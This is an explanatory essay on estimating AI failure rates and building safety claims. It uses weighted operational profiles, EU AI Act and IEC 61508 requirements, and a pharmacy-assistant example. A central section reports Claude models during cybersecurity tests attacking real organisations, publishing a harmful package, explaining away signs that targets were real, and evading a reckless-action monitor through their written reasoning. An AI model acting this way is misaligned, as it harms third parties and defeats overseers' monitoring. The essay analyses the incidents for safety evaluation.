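| Conditions | Share of use in summer | Share of use in winter | Failure probability |
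|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 75% | 0.01% |
| Dim light | 9% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Stirred-up sediment | 1% | 5% | 5% |

The same classifier has a failure rate of 0.077% in summer and 0.30% in winter. An unweighted average over the three groups would be 1.7%, well above the rate in either season. Once the developer knows the failure probability in each group, a change in the operational profile requires new weights but no new tests.

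Dong and colleagues prefer an estimate of the average failure rate to worst-case measures. They think worst-case measures are often misleading for a whole network, because hardly any network withstands every perturbation of every input.

The estimate assumes that every cell has a single correct label, which requires inputs of different classes to be at least a certain distance apart. If a cell straddles the border between two classes, the test will count some correct answers as failures and some failures as correct answers. The estimate also assumes that the samples within a cell resemble the inputs the system receives there. If they don't, pᵢ will be wrong.

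The operational data also has to be representative, and it is least informative about rare conditions. A cell with no data nearby gets almost no weight, however likely the system is to fail there. The simplest form of step 4 also treats errors in the weights and errors in the failure probabilities as independent. If the weights and probabilities are both too low for unusual inputs, the errors will compound.

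Nobody can test every cell when the inputs are images. Splitting the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image in half gives 2³⁰⁷² cells, a 925-digit number. The tester has to sample cells, or first compress each image into a much shorter list of numbers. The safety case then needs evidence that the sample or the compression didn't leave out the cells where failures occur. Dong and colleagues tried their methods on simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application, and describe several of these problems as open.

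### A tiny rate and serious harm

A failure rate may reveal little about how severe the failures are, as Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests shows. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs (one in 23,501, or about 0.004%), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

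The models were supposed to break into fictional targets in a simulation and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional target and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

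Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) updated the count to four incidents involving seven runs. The first review had missed a set of runs with internet access, including one from January 2026 in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal use. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

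The failure rate depends heavily on which runs we count. To study the behaviour more closely, Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of this exercise.

| Runs counted | Runs with a serious failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in the July review | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,501 |
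| All transcripts in the September search | 7 of about 481 million | about 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | 82% of 150 | about 4 in 5 |

Between July and September, the rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though Anthropic had found another incident. Most of the added transcripts came from situations where such an incident was unlikely or impossible, so the lower rate doesn't mean anything became safer. The simulated exercise comes closer to showing what the model does in dangerous conditions. But an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in use.

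None of the three rates measures how often the released products fail, because the models ran without the safeguards that protect those products. Anthropic's later checks indicated that its cybersecurity filters would have blocked all three July incidents, and the company considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the review shows that a rate of 0.004% can include break-ins at several organisations, and that no one could have worked out from the rate what the failures would do.

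Other premises also failed in these incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, so a count based on complaints would have been zero. A monitoring program designed to catch reckless actions flagged only about 1% of what Claude Mythos 5 did, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the program only the actions and their results, without the model's written reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The same run could therefore count as harmless or as a failure, depending on whether the program's input included that reasoning.

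Anthropic had little warning from its tests before release. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake. None of its tests had combined an impossible cybersecurity task with mixed signs of whether the targets were real.

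In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had been misled about their surroundings. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and to continue recklessly. It has asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. Anthropic says that building tests representative of how a model will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

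A model can also fail more often because it recognises a test. In the simulated exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better when they believe the consequences are real, but they might also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A developer therefore can't assume that the failure rate from a simulated test is too high or too low.

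### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain products. They must also perform consistently throughout their lifetime and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having backups. Developers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

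Article 15 treats deliberate attacks separately from accidental faults. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail and against tampering with training data. An average failure rate under random perturbations would therefore cover only part of what the article requires.

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, developers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Developers choose these themselves, but must do so before testing. Measuring a 0.1% failure rate and then setting the threshold at 0.1% would not meet this requirement. Developers must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

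These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Some general safety standards set numerical limits on failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, the lowest level allows less than one failure in 10 uses, and the highest allows less than one in 10,000. A failure rate of 0.1% per use is in the middle of these levels. For functions that run continuously, the highest level allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A test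 result alone doesn't qualify a system for a level, because the standard also regulates how developers design and check the software.

These limits apply to a complete safety function in its intended use, not to AI robustness in general. ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international documents on the robustness of neural networks, describes how to assess robustness but doesn't set a failure rate that every network must meet. A universal limit would make little sense because the same failure rate can be harmless in a film recommender and unacceptable in a braking system.

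In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) gives a more practical reason why standards seldom require a measured failure rate for software. He shows that developers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but thinks this is unlikely to be practical in every case, which makes it a poor objective for a standard. Where measurement is possible, however, a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. The lack of a legally required rate is therefore no reason to avoid setting one for a particular system.

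### Rewriting the claim

The pharmacy could make its claim easier to support by limiting what the assistant does. It could send dictated messages and questions about children straight to a pharmacist, and have a pharmacist read every other answer before the patient sees it. If pharmacists caught at least 95% of dangerous overdoses in a trial with planted errors, the upper limit of 300 overdoses per million questions would fall to 15. The assistant with this check would then let through fewer dangerous overdoses than pharmacists who answer the questions themselves, if those pharmacists make about 40 such mistakes per million.

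The comparison depends on pharmacists being as alert in daily work, where overdoses are very rare, as they were in a trial with many overdoses. The pharmacy can check this by continuing to plant occasional errors. Pharmacists also have to look for missing interaction warnings, which the original test didn't measure.

Instead of "fails 0.1% of the time, so it is safe", the developer could then write:

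> We sampled 10,000 typed questions from adult patients at random from one month's use and added typos to them. This version of the assistant gave a wrong dose in 10 of its answers. If the questions stay similar, we estimate with 95% confidence that at most 0.17% of its answers give a wrong dose and at most 0.03% a dangerous overdose. We consider it acceptable for typed questions from adults, as long as a pharmacist approves every answer and continues to catch at least 95% of dangerous overdoses. We have not tested it against deliberate attempts to mislead it. This assessment expires when we change the model or its instructions, or when the mix of questions changes.
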